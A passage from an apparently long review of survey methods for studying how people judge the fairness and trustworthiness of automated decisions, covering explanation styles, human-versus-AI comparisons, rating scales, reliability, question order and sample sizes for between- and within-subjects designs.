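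| What respondents saw | Informational justice | Trustworthiness | Felt they lacked information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refusal only | 2.71 | 3.01 | 79% |
| Also the inputs and the applicant's values | 2.93 | 3.10 | 46% |
| Also a ranking of the inputs by importance | 3.30 | 3.43 | 37% |
| Also three changes that would have led to approval | 3.68 | 3.51 | 22% |

The ratings rise at every step, although the first rise is too small to rule out chance. The three suggested changes appeared only alongside all the other information, so the last rise, of 0.38 points, could come from the sensitivity style or from having more to read. The first comparison has another problem, because respondents who saw only the refusal, unlike everyone else, did not learn that a computer had made the decision.

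The rise in informational justice is also less impressive than it looks. A pilot study by the same group, *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021), measured it by asking respondents whether the system "explains decision-making procedures thoroughly" and whether they had enough information to judge the procedures. People who receive more information should agree more with such statements, even if they strongly object to the decision itself.

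Ratings of trustworthiness rose less. In Schoeffer and colleagues' statistical model, trust rose because people felt better informed. Among people who felt equally well informed, those given more information reported slightly lower trust, possibly because the longer explanations gave them more to object to. One respondent, for example, thought it unfair that the lender used gender and wanted to know how much it had counted, although it came last in the ranking.

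### The same reasons from a person and a machine

The effect of an explanation may also depend on who gives it. In *Perceptions of Fairness and Trustworthiness Based on Explanations*, Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl gave 196 respondents the fullest kind of explanation, with the inputs, a ranking of those inputs and three changes that would have led to approval. Half read that an automated system had refused the loan and explained why, and the other half read that a company representative had done so. The automated system scored higher on informational justice (3.68 against 3.47), but trustworthiness did not differ significantly.

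Identical wording is a sensible control, but readers may still find one situation less normal than the other. People expect a program to rank eleven inputs in exact order, but a loan officer who does so, and includes the applicant's gender in the list, seems rather strange. This difference could partly explain the machine's small advantage.

Schoeffer and colleagues also conclude that knowledge of AI changes the result, because the machine scored significantly higher only among people who rated their own knowledge above the median. But they tested the two halves of the sample separately, and finding a significant gap in only one half doesn't show that the gaps differ. Showing that would require a direct test of the difference between the gaps.

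*Rejected by an AI?* (2025) tested the effect of an explanation directly by independently varying who made the decision and whether the rejection letter explained it. The 921 respondents, a quota sample of working-age Austrians, imagined applying for a senior marketing job, being asked interview questions that felt too personal, and then being rejected. Either an AI or a human recruiter had conducted the interview and chosen the candidates. Half the letters gave no reason, while the other half explained that the top candidates had senior management experience and at least 15 years of relevant experience.

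The explanation raised the AI's average ratings by 0.32 to 0.52 points on a 5-point scale, depending on the question, and the human's by at most 0.2. The AI's rating for outcome fairness rose from 1.86 to 2.18, the same as the human recruiter's rating without an explanation. The explanation helped the AI significantly more than the human on outcome fairness and interpersonal treatment. It also helped the AI more on process fairness and willingness to recommend the company, but those differences were not significant. The paper counts two of its predictions that explanations would help the human more as supported, even though they helped the AI more.

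All of these averages are well below the midpoint of 3, so an explained rejection still seemed unfair to most people. The explanation described the successful candidates' experience, but not how the AI had assessed the interview or why the questions were so personal. Yet people who read it rated the process as fairer and felt that the company had treated them with more respect. Perhaps they inferred from the stated criteria that the process was orderly, or perhaps any reason would have had the same effect. The study can't distinguish between these possibilities because it had no placebic letter.

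An organisation's explanation of its decisions can also cover human involvement. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, varied this in a scenario about a city that looks for illegal holiday rentals. In one version, an AI system decides whether to send the owner a warning, while in the other it flags the property and a civil servant decides. The researchers also varied whether the system calculates a probability or checks for set criteria, and whether it uses public records or camera footage. Combining the three factors gave eight conditions, with 223 respondents.

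Respondents rated the version with a civil servant as more able, more benevolent and more honest than the version without one. On a scale from −3 to 3, benevolence averaged −0.49 with the civil servant and −1.68 without, so respondents did not see even the human version as benevolent. Whether the system used probabilities or set conditions made no significant difference to perceived integrity. This is surprising, because 20 of the 21 property owners whom the researchers had interviewed beforehand judged integrity by the basis for the decision, and some wanted to know exactly which rule they had broken. People's survey ratings may not depend on the information they ask for in interviews.

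Including the civil servant also raised perceived fairness, by 1.25 points on a 7-point item. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that this happened because people saw the decision-maker as more able and honest. That is plausible, but the researchers randomized only the civil servant's presence, not people's opinions about ability and honesty, which they measured. Someone who simply liked the arrangement would probably have rated everything highly. Respondents also had to take the civil servant's role on trust. Yurrita and colleagues warn that in practice human intervention can shrink to confirming whatever the AI suggests. A city where that happened could publish the same description and get the same high ratings.

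### When a good explanation lowers the rating

A higher fairness rating does not necessarily mean a better explanation, as Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) show in *Explaining Models*. They wrote programs to generate explanations in the four styles from Binns and colleagues, using a real model that predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend. This let them explain the same prediction in all four styles. In the scenario, the predictions helped a judge with bail decisions.

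The researchers trained the model once on raw court records with a known racial bias and once on records processed to reduce that bias. Each of the 160 MTurk workers saw one explanation style and one version of the model, which left 20 people per group. Everyone judged six defendants, including two chosen because the raw-data model would have made the opposite prediction if their race had been different.

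Respondents rated the predictions for these two defendants as less fair than the others, as one would hope. The difference in ratings was larger when they read sensitivity explanations than when they read input-influence ones. This makes sense because the sensitivity explanation stated that a different race would have changed the prediction. The input-influence explanation showed the same list of weights for every defendant, so readers had to work out for themselves when race had changed the prediction.

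This depended on what respondents already believed. About a third thought it fair, or neither fair nor unfair, to use race in such predictions, and they did not rate the raw-data model lower. Dodge and colleagues found only after accounting for these views that sensitivity explanations were especially good at exposing the problem in the raw-data model. They chose that analysis by trying several combinations of personal characteristics and dropping those that made no significant difference, so this part of the result needs repeating with more than 20 people per group.

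### Persuading and informing

An explanation persuades if people think better of the decision after reading it. It informs if they can judge the decision more accurately. Binns and colleagues worried about this too, and cautioned that a style might raise ratings by playing on people's biases. A survey that uses only sound decisions, or only collects ratings, can't tell the two apart. These invented results show how badly it could go wrong:

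| Explanation | Fairness rating, sound system | Fairness rating, flawed system | Average rating | Comprehension questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 40% |
| Placebic | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 40% |
| Informative | 3.6 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 75% |

Average ratings were highest with the placebic explanation and lowest with the informative one, but only the informative explanation helped participants distinguish the sound system from the flawed one. The gap between the two systems' ratings was 1.4 points with the informative explanation and zero with the placebic explanation or no explanation.

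This measure requires a flaw that researchers can define without asking the respondents, since a third of Dodge and colleagues' respondents did not object to the use of race. The flaw could be a breach of anti-discrimination law or a plain error, such as counting the same debt twice. Researchers also need a working system to check the explanations against. Binns and colleagues wrote their explanations by hand without a working model, so their study could not have tested whether the explanations were accurate.

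Comprehension questions are easier to add. A survey could ask respondents who have read Tomasz's letter whether the bank would lend him £6,000, or what it would decide about a new applicant. The questions should cover what each style of letter is meant to explain, because a question about smaller loans favours the sensitivity letter, which contains the answer. They should come after the fairness ratings, so that they don't make people study the letter more closely than they otherwise would. Asking people whether they understand is no substitute for testing them. In a study by Chromik and colleagues, described by Shymanski and colleagues, people rated their own understanding lower after a test of it.

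Researchers can also vary the system's accuracy and the explanation's faithfulness together. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) used classifiers that were right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time, with a faithful explanation, a random one or none. Explanations never raised the trust that people reported, even for the classifier that was nearly always wrong. With the 76% classifier, random explanations lowered trust significantly and faithful ones did not, so people seem to have noticed when the reasons made no sense. The results offer some reassurance that a fluent explanation cannot make people trust a very inaccurate system, though few real lenders would use one as inaccurate as the worst classifier tested.

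A more demanding test is whether explanations help people make better decisions. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 people without expertise to grant or refuse parole in invented cases. They decided alone, with an AI's recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's possible ethnic bias. Participants' decisions showed less ethnic and sex bias with the charts than when they decided alone, but the improvement over recommendations without charts was only marginal. The researchers had generated the bias figures randomly, so the charts contained no real information about the recommendations. The charts may have reminded participants to be fair, so better decisions don't prove that people learned anything true about the system.

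## Choosing the questions and the rating scale

Researchers infer perceived fairness from the answers to a few questions, so their results depend on how they word the questions, which answers they offer and what they ask first.

### Turning a concept into statements

Many researchers start from Colquitt's 2001 measure of workplace fairness. *It is Giving Major Satisfaction* (2024), a survey of software practitioners, describes it as 20 questions on distributive, procedural, interpersonal and informational fairness, which Colquitt based on earlier studies and tested in a university classroom and a manufacturing company. *Skin-Deep Bias* (2026), an experiment with an AI job interviewer, used seven procedural and four distributive items adapted from Colquitt's measure.

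Starke and colleagues suggest building a measure of procedural justice from six criteria that the psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed in 1980. For Tomasz, the invented applicant whose bank refused him a loan, the statements might look like this:

| Criterion | Statement to rate | Possible trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | "The system would treat anyone with the same details in the same way" | Nearly everyone may agree, because computers follow rules |
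| Freedom from bias | "The system judged Tomasz without prejudice" | Some people think only humans can be prejudiced |
| Accuracy | "The system used accurate information about Tomasz" | The scenario may not mention this |
| Correctability | "Tomasz could get a wrong decision changed" | Respondents have to guess unless the scenario mentions appeals |
| Representativeness | "The system took account of the concerns of people like Tomasz" | It is unclear who "people like Tomasz" are |
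| Ethicality | "The process met ethical standards" | This is close to asking whether the process was fair |

Asking respondents to rate separate statements can reveal what they object to. In a hiring experiment by Kaibel and colleagues, described by Starke and colleagues, participants rated algorithms as more consistent but less personable than humans. A single question about fairness might not have shown either difference.

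Each statement should contain only one idea. Binns and colleagues combined two when they asked whether the person deserved the outcome "given their circumstances or behaviour". People in their lab study treated these two grounds very differently. One thought that careless drivers deserved to be denied cheap insurance, while another pointed out that nobody chooses their gender or where they were born. Someone who holds both views has no clear way to answer if a decision is based partly on driving and partly on age.

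Statements written for human decisions may also make little sense for a computer, so Binns and colleagues dropped questions such as whether people had been able to express their views. People can still have opinions about how a machine treats them. One lab participant called the system "rude" and thought its exact cut-offs were "mean", and Binns and colleagues suggest that later studies return to the subject. Respondents in the Austrian job-rejection experiment rated how an AI recruiter had treated them. Perhaps the problem is with questions about being heard, because they assume a listener, while a rejection letter can be polite whether a person or a computer wrote it.

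Binns and colleagues put "I agree with the decision" first because pretest respondents had used the other statements to express whether they agreed with it. Without this item, someone who thought Tomasz should have got the loan might rate the process as unfair without considering it. Adding the item was sensible, but the researchers don't report a comparison with a version that lacked it, so it is unclear how well it worked.

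### One item or several

Lee measured fairness with a single question in the experiment on managers and algorithms. A single question is quick to answer and lets respondents apply their own ideas of fairness, but those ideas vary a lot. *The Human Must Remain the Central Focus* collected 3,697 written explanations of fairness ratings for automated decisions and used 23 codes to sort them. Some respondents wrote about the lack of a human element, others about poor data or the effects of AI on society, so two people who give the same rating may have quite different complaints.

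Single answers are also noisy, because people misread a word or hesitate between two options. Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that reflects real differences between respondents rather than noise. If one item has a reliability of 0.5, the average of three equally reliable items on the same concept has a reliability of 3 × 0.5 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 0.75. This assumes that rating points can be averaged, which is a question for the analysis. The number of respondents needed to detect a given difference is inversely proportional to reliability, so a three-item scale with 43 people per group would do about as well as a single item with 65.

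Measuring each concept with several items makes the survey longer. In the between-subjects study by Binns and colleagues, two more items on each of the three justice concepts would have added 72 ratings to the 60 that each person already gave, and tired respondents give noisier answers. Using several items per concept is much easier when each person reads only one case.

### What Cronbach's alpha does and doesn't show

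Researchers usually report the reliability of a scale as Cronbach's alpha. For a scale with *k* items,

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

Variance measures how widely scores spread around their average. If the items are uncorrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is zero. If people who score high on one item also score high on the others, the totals spread out much more and alpha approaches 1.

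Suppose five respondents rate three statements about a loan decision from 1 to 5:

| Respondent | Consistent | Accurate | Unbiased | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| Variance | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 12.5 |

The item variances add up to 5, so α = 3/2 × (1 − 5/12.5) = 0.90. Many researchers accept anything above 0.7.

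A scale can have a high alpha even when its items measure more than one concept. For example, a scale might have five items about the explanation and five about the outcome. Suppose items on the same subject correlate at 0.6 and items on different subjects at 0.1. If the items have equal variances, alpha is still 0.83, although the total score mixes two nearly unrelated opinions.

Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues, in *On a Scale of 1 to 5*, adapted fairness items from workplace research to AI chatbots and tried them on 122 Americans. Alpha was adequate, but factor analysis, which looks for groups of items whose answers rise and fall together, didn't show the dimensions from the original research. A researcher who had checked only alpha might have reported separate scores for outcomes, respectful treatment and explanations, though the answers didn't support that division. Tolsdorf and colleagues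 suspect that other studies using adapted versions of the same scale have this problem. The items in *On a Scale of 1 to 5* were about chatbots in general, however, and respondents who read about a particular refusal might draw finer distinctions.

Alpha can also be high because the items repeat one another. The chatbot scale had separate items on whether outcomes were "just" and whether they were "fair". *Four essays on reactions to algorithmic decision-making and their boundary conditions* (Moritz, 2025) reports a trust scale with an alpha of 0.97 among accepted job applicants and 0.98 among rejected ones. Values that high suggest that some items could be removed without much loss.

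Alpha also does not show whether a scale measures the right thing. If all respondents treat every statement as a question about whether they agree with the decision, their answers will be very consistent and alpha will be high.

### Answer options

A seven-point scale records more small differences in opinion than a five-point scale, especially near the ends. Adding points stops helping once people can't tell neighbouring ones apart, and on a scale from 0 to 100 many people pick round numbers.

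The labels on a scale also affect what its ratings mean. Lee's fairness scale ran from "very unfair" to "very fair", so its middle point meant neither fair nor unfair. Lima and colleagues used a scale with the same number of points but ran it from "not fair at all" to "very fair", so its middle point means something like "moderately fair". A respondent with no view would choose the middle of Lee's scale but might not know which point to choose on the other. An average just below the middle is mildly negative on Lee's scale and arguably mildly positive on the other. Lima and colleagues measured support for the algorithm from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support", so the middle of that scale is neutral. Labelling every point, rather than only the ends, leaves less to guess about what each point means.

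A midpoint lets people who are truly undecided say so, but it also attracts people who don't know or think the question makes no sense. Their answers can create a difference between conditions. Suppose respondents with an opinion give an average rating of 2 on a 5-point item, whether a manager or an algorithm decided. If 10% of the manager group and 30% of the algorithm group have no opinion and tick 3, the averages are 2.1 and 2.3, and the algorithm looks slightly fairer. Removing the midpoint would force these people to pick a side, which may be worse.

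A "don't know" or "not applicable" option separates respondents who can't answer a question from those who are undecided. *Dynamic Fairness Perceptions in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), an experiment with a robot called Nao, excluded "NA" responses before calculating the reliability of its trust scales. That is reasonable, but the resulting alphas of 0.92 and 0.90 don't show how well the questions suited the people who chose "NA". If more people choose this option in the algorithm condition than in the manager condition, excluding them also makes the groups less comparable. Researchers should report how many people chose it in each condition, since a large difference is itself a finding.

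Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read. This agreement bias could affect the ratings collected by Binns and colleagues, because agreeing with any of their five statements favours the decision or its explanation. If the bias is equally strong in every group, it cancels out in comparisons between groups, but it still raises the ratings and makes the statements look more closely related than they are. Researchers can add unfavourable statements, such as "The process was arbitrary", and reverse their scores. They can also avoid agree-or-disagree statements by asking a direct question, such as "How fair or unfair was the process?"

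People may respond differently to unfavourable statements than to favourable ones, and this may have affected the results of a widely used trust questionnaire. Scharowski (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, had 1,485 people use it to rate trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems. The questionnaire was meant to measure one thing, but the answers fell into two groups, trust and distrust. Scharowski argues that these are separate attitudes. The split may instead come from the wording of the statements, in which case reversing the scores for unfavourable statements and averaging all the answers wouldn't fully solve the problem.

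### What to ask first

An early question can change how people answer later ones. Moritz put the items within each scale in random order so that position wouldn't consistently affect any one item. Binns and colleagues couldn't randomise their agreement item because its purpose required it to come first. But people who have just disagreed with a decision may then rate the process lower too, to sound consistent. A survey could test this by putting the agreement item first for half the respondents and last for the other half.

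The same problem arises with fairness and acceptance. If people rate fairness first, they will probably have it in mind when they say whether they would accept the decision, and the two answers will look more closely linked. If they rate acceptance first, they may use the fairness items to justify that answer. Lindermayr and colleagues propose that fairness and acceptance affect each other outside surveys too, with acceptance changing people's judgements of fairness over time, but they have not yet tested this. *Skin-Deep Bias* measured acceptance first and fairness later, after participants had learned that they had not got the job and had said how they felt about it. Its fairness ratings therefore include a reaction to the rejection, and perhaps to the question about feelings.

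In experiments on hiring and bail by Lima and colleagues, rating the fairness of such decisions in general did not significantly change how respondents then rated the algorithm, which is somewhat reassuring about question order. But order could easily have a stronger effect when a survey asks about the fairness of a particular refusal and then immediately about accepting that refusal.

It makes sense to put the most important question first, where no other rating can affect it. If fairness and acceptance matter equally, researchers can randomise which comes first and check whether the order made a difference. (Whether people who say they would accept a decision actually do so is another matter.)

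### Linked concepts or one verdict

Binns and colleagues calculated Spearman correlations to test whether the links between kinds of justice also hold for automated decisions. These correlations compare the rank order of two sets of answers and range from −1 to 1.

| Statements | Correlation | Place in the list |
|---|---|---|
| Fair process and deserved outcome | 0.69 | 4 and 5 |
| Fair process and appropriate factors | 0.60 | 4 and 3 |
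| Appropriate factors and deserved outcome | 0.51 | 3 and 5 |
| Fair process and understanding | 0.40 | 4 and 2 |
| Appropriate factors and understanding | 0.40 | 3 and 2 |
| Understanding and deserved outcome | 0.36 | 2 and 5 |

For comparison, Binns and colleagues cite a 2001 meta-analysis of 45 studies of human settings, which found a correlation of 0.48 between procedural and distributive justice. They conclude that their own results are largely in line with the older research. On that reading, people think about the process and the outcome separately, but a fair process gives them a reason to consider the outcome deserved.

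The other reading is that respondents form one overall verdict and give it several times. The pretest supports this reading, because people used the justice statements to say whether they agreed. The pilot study by Schoeffer's group, *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making*, also supports it. Ratings of procedural fairness correlated at 0.78 with ratings of trustworthiness but at only 0.47 with informational fairness. Lindermayr and colleagues expect people to judge fairness partly through mental shortcuts, particularly when they have little time or motivation, which may well be true of paid respondents with 60 ratings to give.

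A single verdict can't explain all the ratings, however. Understanding has the weakest correlations in the table, so at least some respondents distinguished between understanding a decision and approving of it. People can also separate fairness from support. In the hiring experiment by Lima and colleagues, respondents rated the algorithm that favoured marginalised groups as less fair and less objective than the control algorithm, but their trust in it and support for it were not significantly lower.

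The gap between 0.69 and 0.48 is weak evidence that people connect process and outcome more closely when a machine decides. Binns and colleagues did not survey anyone about human decisions, and much of the older research used a different method, relying on people's own experience of decisions. Their respondents also rated a series of cases, and if some cases seemed better justified than others in every respect, as they may have, that would raise all the correlations. The order of the statements could matter too, since the two strongest correlations are between neighbouring statements and the weakest is between the two furthest apart. But neighbouring statements also express similar ideas, so only a randomised order could show how much of the pattern comes from position.

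A common check, which Moritz used, is to include a marker, a question on an unrelated subject. If answers to the marker correlate at *m* with the other ratings, a standard correction changes a correlation *r* to (r − m) / (1 − m). To bring 0.69 down to 0.48, *m* would have to be about 0.40, which is high for an unrelated question. But a marker mainly detects general habits, such as agreeing with everything. It would miss a respondent who dislikes this particular refusal and rates it low on every item.

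A better test would change only how justified the outcome seems and include a statement that should be unaffected. Half the respondents could read that Tomasz had missed two payments, and half that he had never missed one. Both letters would list the same inputs. Everyone would then rate "The bank told Tomasz which details it used." If fewer people agree when Tomasz has never missed a payment, their opinion of the outcome has probably affected their answer to a factual question.

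### Whether "fair" means the same for a program

Some lab participants doubted that fairness applied to a computer. One found it hard to say whether a decision was fair or deserved because a computer just does what someone tells it to do. Another called a decision "not fair at all really" but understandable from the company's point of view. A third said that a person deserved the outcome given how the model had judged him, but would have argued otherwise in court. This participant could honestly have chosen either end of the scale.

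If people apply different standards to a manager and a program, a gap in ratings may not be a gap in perceived fairness. Researchers can partly check this by testing measurement invariance, which means that a scale works in the same way in each group. The test treats each answer as

answer = starting level + weight × underlying opinion + noise

and asks whether progressively more of this equation is the same in both groups:

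| Level of invariance | What is the same in both groups |
|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which concept |
| Metric | Also the weights, so a change in opinion moves each item equally |
| Scalar | Also the starting levels, so people with the same opinion give the same average answer |
| Strict | Also the amount of noise |

Comparing group averages requires scalar invariance. Suppose respondents consider a program and a manager equally fair, but rate the program 0.8 points lower on just one of the four items, "The process took Tomasz's personal situation into account". The program's average across the four items will then be 0.2 points lower.

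Moritz used this test in an online experiment in which 483 German participants took a simulated job assessment, and a manager, an algorithm or a combination of the two supposedly accepted or rejected them. The test checked whether the scales worked alike for accepted and rejected applicants. The index of how well the model fits the data was 0.992 at the configural and metric levels, 0.991 at the scalar level and 0.983 at the strict level. No step lowered it by more than 0.01, the usual limit, so Moritz could compare the two groups. The test did not compare people judged by a manager with people judged by an algorithm, which is the comparison that matters most for claims about machines.

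Researchers can't run this test on a single item, and they can't have much confidence in the results for groups as small as Lee's 28. The test also can't detect when people hold programs to a lower standard on every item, because all the answers shift together and the shift looks the same as a real difference in opinion. The best way to notice this is to ask some respondents to explain their ratings in their own words, as the lab study did.

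### Comparing studies that ask different questions

Starke and colleagues found no validated scale for the perceived fairness of automated decisions. In their 2021 review of 39 studies, they counted seven that used a single item and 16 that adapted existing fairness scales. Three more inferred fairness from which system people preferred, although someone can prefer one system and still think both are unfair. The rating scales had five, seven or nine points. In the 2022 version of the review, which covers 58 studies, they again found that the measures varied widely. Tolsdorf and colleagues examined 43 studies from the review and found that 19 used single items and only one had even partly validated its measure.

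Classifying the studies is difficult. The number of single-item studies in the 2021 review is seven in the text but ten in the overview table. The table also lists interactional fairness among the concepts in the study by Binns and colleagues, although they dropped it after the pretest.

Differences in the number of scale points are the easiest to adjust for. Lee's gap of 2.72 points between managers and algorithms is 45% of the range of a 7-point scale, or 1.8 points on a 5-point scale. But this conversion assumes that respondents use both scales in the same way, and it can't correct for different labels or questions. Some computer scientists define procedural fairness as the use of acceptable inputs, while social scientists usually include consistency and the chance to have a decision reversed. A lender that uses only acceptable data but allows no appeals could therefore score well in a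 survey based on the first definition and badly in one based on the second. Starke and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement between studies to the lack of a shared theory behind such definitions.

Scharowski (2025) makes a similar complaint about research on trust, where many questionnaires appear in only one study. New scales will help only if they fit the question. Mishra and Khazanchi (2025), in *Perceived Fairness and the Machine Learning Development Process*, work on a scale for how fairly people develop a system, but someone refused a loan can't judge how the system was developed. Until there is a validated scale for automated decisions, researchers can at least repeat one question from an earlier study word for word, with the same answer options, alongside their own items. If the repeated question gives a result similar to the earlier study's and the new items don't, the wording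 of the new items is the first thing to check.

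## One condition per person or several

A respondent's rating of the same words can also depend on what else they have read. Someone who sees only the letter about Daniel's default might accept it as a reason for refusing Tomasz. After reading another bank's letter, which gives the amount Tomasz could have borrowed, they may find the one about Daniel rather useless. Researchers therefore have to decide whether each person sees one version or several. Binns and colleagues tried both and got different results.

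### What random assignment identifies

Suppose a survey lets respondents click on a link to find out why the bank refused Tomasz. People who click may be more suspicious of banks. If those people would rate the refusal 2.4 on average without the explanation, the others rate it 2.9, and reading the explanation raises anyone's rating by 0.3, then the people who clicked give an average of 2.7. This is still below 2.9, so the explanation appears to lower ratings although it raises them.

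Let D be 1 for people who read the explanation and 0 for people who don't. Y(1) and Y(0) are again the ratings that a person would give with and without it, and E stands for an average. The gap between the two groups is

E[Y(1) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D = 1] + (E[Y(0) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 0])

The first term on the right is the effect on the people who read the explanation, here 0.3. The part in brackets is selection bias, here 2.4 − 2.9 = −0.5. Random assignment makes the selection bias zero on average, because a coin toss has nothing to do with anyone's opinion of banks. It also makes the readers typical of the whole sample, which leaves

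E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 0]

The average effect is the difference between the two group means. List (2025), in *The Experimentalist Looks Within*, points out that comparing group means works because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, which is not true of medians. Researchers cannot tell from the two means how many people the explanation helped. An average gain of 0.3 points could mean that everyone became slightly more positive, or that 65% went up by a point and 35% went down by one.

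In a within-subjects design, each person rates both versions, but they have already read one version when they rate the other. Using the second rating as the missing one therefore requires three extra assumptions, which List sets out. Everyone must complete every condition, the rating a person would give a version must not change with time (through tiredness, for instance), and the effect of one version must not persist into the next. List considers the last assumption the hardest to meet. It is especially hard to meet with explanations, because people are likely to remember a useful letter when they rate the next version half a minute later.

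### Ratings without a common yardstick

Showing each person one version avoids that problem, but people who see different versions may judge them by different standards. In 1999 the psychologist Michael Birnbaum asked people to rate how large a number was, from 1 ("very very small") to 10 ("very very large"). One group gave 9 an average rating of 5.13, while another gave 221 an average of 3.10. Birnbaum's explanation was that people compared 9 with other one-digit numbers, among which it is large, and 221 with other three-digit numbers, among which it is small.

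Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2019), in *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment*, repeated the experiment with different answer scales and different numbers:

| Numbers rated by separate groups | Answer scale | Average ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 9 and 221 | Original, 1 to 10 | 6.10 and 4.51 |
| 9 and 221 | Slider without numbers | 2.61 and 3.79 |
| 9 and 009 | Slider without numbers | 2.43 and 1.94 |
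| −2 and 2 | Slider without numbers | 2.37 and 1.58 |

The famous result, that people rate 9 as larger than 221, depends on the original scale. More than half of the people who rated 9 from 1 to 10 gave it a 9, probably because they took the answer scale as the range to compare it with. On the slider, 221 was rated larger. Birnbaum's warning still holds because this confusion can't explain the last two rows of the table. The zeros in 009 suggest a range of three-digit numbers, and the minus sign in −2 suggests a range that includes negative numbers.

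The mistake is easy to spot because everyone knows that 2 is larger than −2, but there is no such check for fairness. In Lee's experiment on managers and algorithms, people who read about a manager may have compared that manager with other managers, while people who read about an algorithm may have compared it with a human. This could create a gap in the ratings or hide one. Greenwald (1976) argued that showing each person only one version does not remove the influence of context, and questioned whether between-subjects results should be the standard for judging within-subjects ones.

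Researchers can reduce the problem by stating the comparison in the question, for example "How fair was this compared with a typical decision by a bank employee?" Respondents will still imagine different bank employees, but both groups will have the same instruction.

### Judging one option or comparing two

The psychologist Christopher Hsee studied the difference between separate evaluation, in which people judge an option by itself, and joint evaluation, in which they see the alternatives too. In his best-known example, people shown only a small, intact second-hand dictionary valued it more highly than people shown only a large one with a torn cover valued theirs. People shown both preferred the large one. This is because few people know how many entries a dictionary should have until they see another, whereas a torn cover is obviously a flaw even without a comparison.

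Explanations have features of both kinds. Any reader can see that losing a loan because of somebody else's default is unpleasant. The lack of advice in the letter about Daniel is harder to notice, and a reader is much more likely to notice it after seeing a letter that offers some. Joint evaluation should therefore favour the sensitivity style.

Surveys can use joint evaluation, in which people compare options side by side, even when each person sees only one condition. In the first experiment in *Beyond Algorithm Aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025), 211 British adults each saw one of 16 versions of a choice about investing their money. Every version presented both an algorithm and a human expert, and included the expected profit from each and whether the investor kept the final say. On a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm), the average answer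 was 3.75, which was not significantly different from the neutral 4.

Schaap and colleagues see little sign here of a general dislike of algorithms. Lee's large gaps are consistent with this, because choosing someone to invest your money differs from judging how a call centre treats its staff, and Lee's respondents knew nothing about how well the algorithm performed. The answers varied widely, so an average near the middle doesn't mean most people were indifferent.

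### How many people each design needs

The other drawback of showing one condition per person is that it takes a lot of people. Statistical power is the probability that a study finds a significant difference when a difference of a given size really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. If the true difference between two groups is *d* standard deviations, where a standard deviation is roughly how far ratings typically lie from their average, then each group needs

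n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% target for statistical power. With groups of 65, as in the study by Binns and colleagues, a comparison reaches that target only if the true difference is at least about 0.49 standard deviations.

| True difference (standard deviations) | People per group for 80% power | Power with 65 per group |
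|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 81% |
| 0.3 | 175 | 40% |
| 0.2 | 393 | 21% |

If ratings have a standard deviation of one point, 0.49 standard deviations is about half a point. In the Austrian job-rejection experiment, the AI recruiter's largest gain in ratings from giving an explanation rather than none was close to that. Two styles of explanation probably differ by less. With a correction for several comparisons, a difference would have to be even larger to be detected.

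Small groups also make statistically significant differences look larger than they are. With 65 people per group, an estimated difference is significant only if it reaches about 0.34 standard deviations. If the true difference is 0.2, any significant estimate in the right direction is at least 70% too large.

Detecting an interaction takes far more people. To test whether an explanation raises a machine's rating more than a human's, researchers compare two differences, each with its own noise, so they need 31.4 / d² people in each of four groups to detect an interaction of size d. An interaction of 0.2 requires 785 people per group, or 3,140 in total. If the explanation raises the machine's rating by 0.2 and the human's by 0.1, the interaction is only 0.1, and the total rises above 12,500.

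A within-subjects design needs far fewer people because it removes stable differences between them. If a person's two ratings correlate at *r*, the study needs 2 × (1 − r) × 7.85 / d² people in total. With a correlation of 0.5, about 197 people are enough to detect a difference of *d* = 0.2, compared with 786 split across two separate groups.

Uhde, Schlicker and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness and Decision-making in Collaborative Shift Scheduling Systems*, used both kinds of comparison in one experiment. They asked 51 healthcare workers, nearly all in Germany, to rate 18 invented disputes over who gets a day off. Each person saw disputes settled on different grounds, such as a pressing need or equal shares, but the disputes they saw were either all settled by software or all settled by the two colleagues together.

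On a 7-point scale, participants rated decisions based on need 0.49 points higher than decisions based on equal shares. Each person rated both kinds of decision, and the difference is clearly significant (t(50) = 3.00). Decisions by the colleagues scored 0.51 points higher than decisions by the software, but different people rated each, and the evidence for a difference is weaker (F(1, 49) = 3.31). Uhde and colleagues report it as significant at the 5% level, although a two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.075. They would have needed about three times as many people to measure this difference as precisely as the first.

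### What carries over from one version to the next

Many survey researchers avoid asking people twice because they fear the first answer will influence the second. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, tested this in six political experiments and found that asking repeatedly gave much the same results as asking once, with greater precision. In one of the six, the same people said whether they supported spending on "welfare" and on "assistance to the poor". Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, reanalysed the answers of 453 of them. In the first answers alone, the difference between the two wordings was 0.289 points on a 3-point scale, with a standard error of 0.070. With both answers included, the difference was 0.278 points, with a standard error of 0.033.

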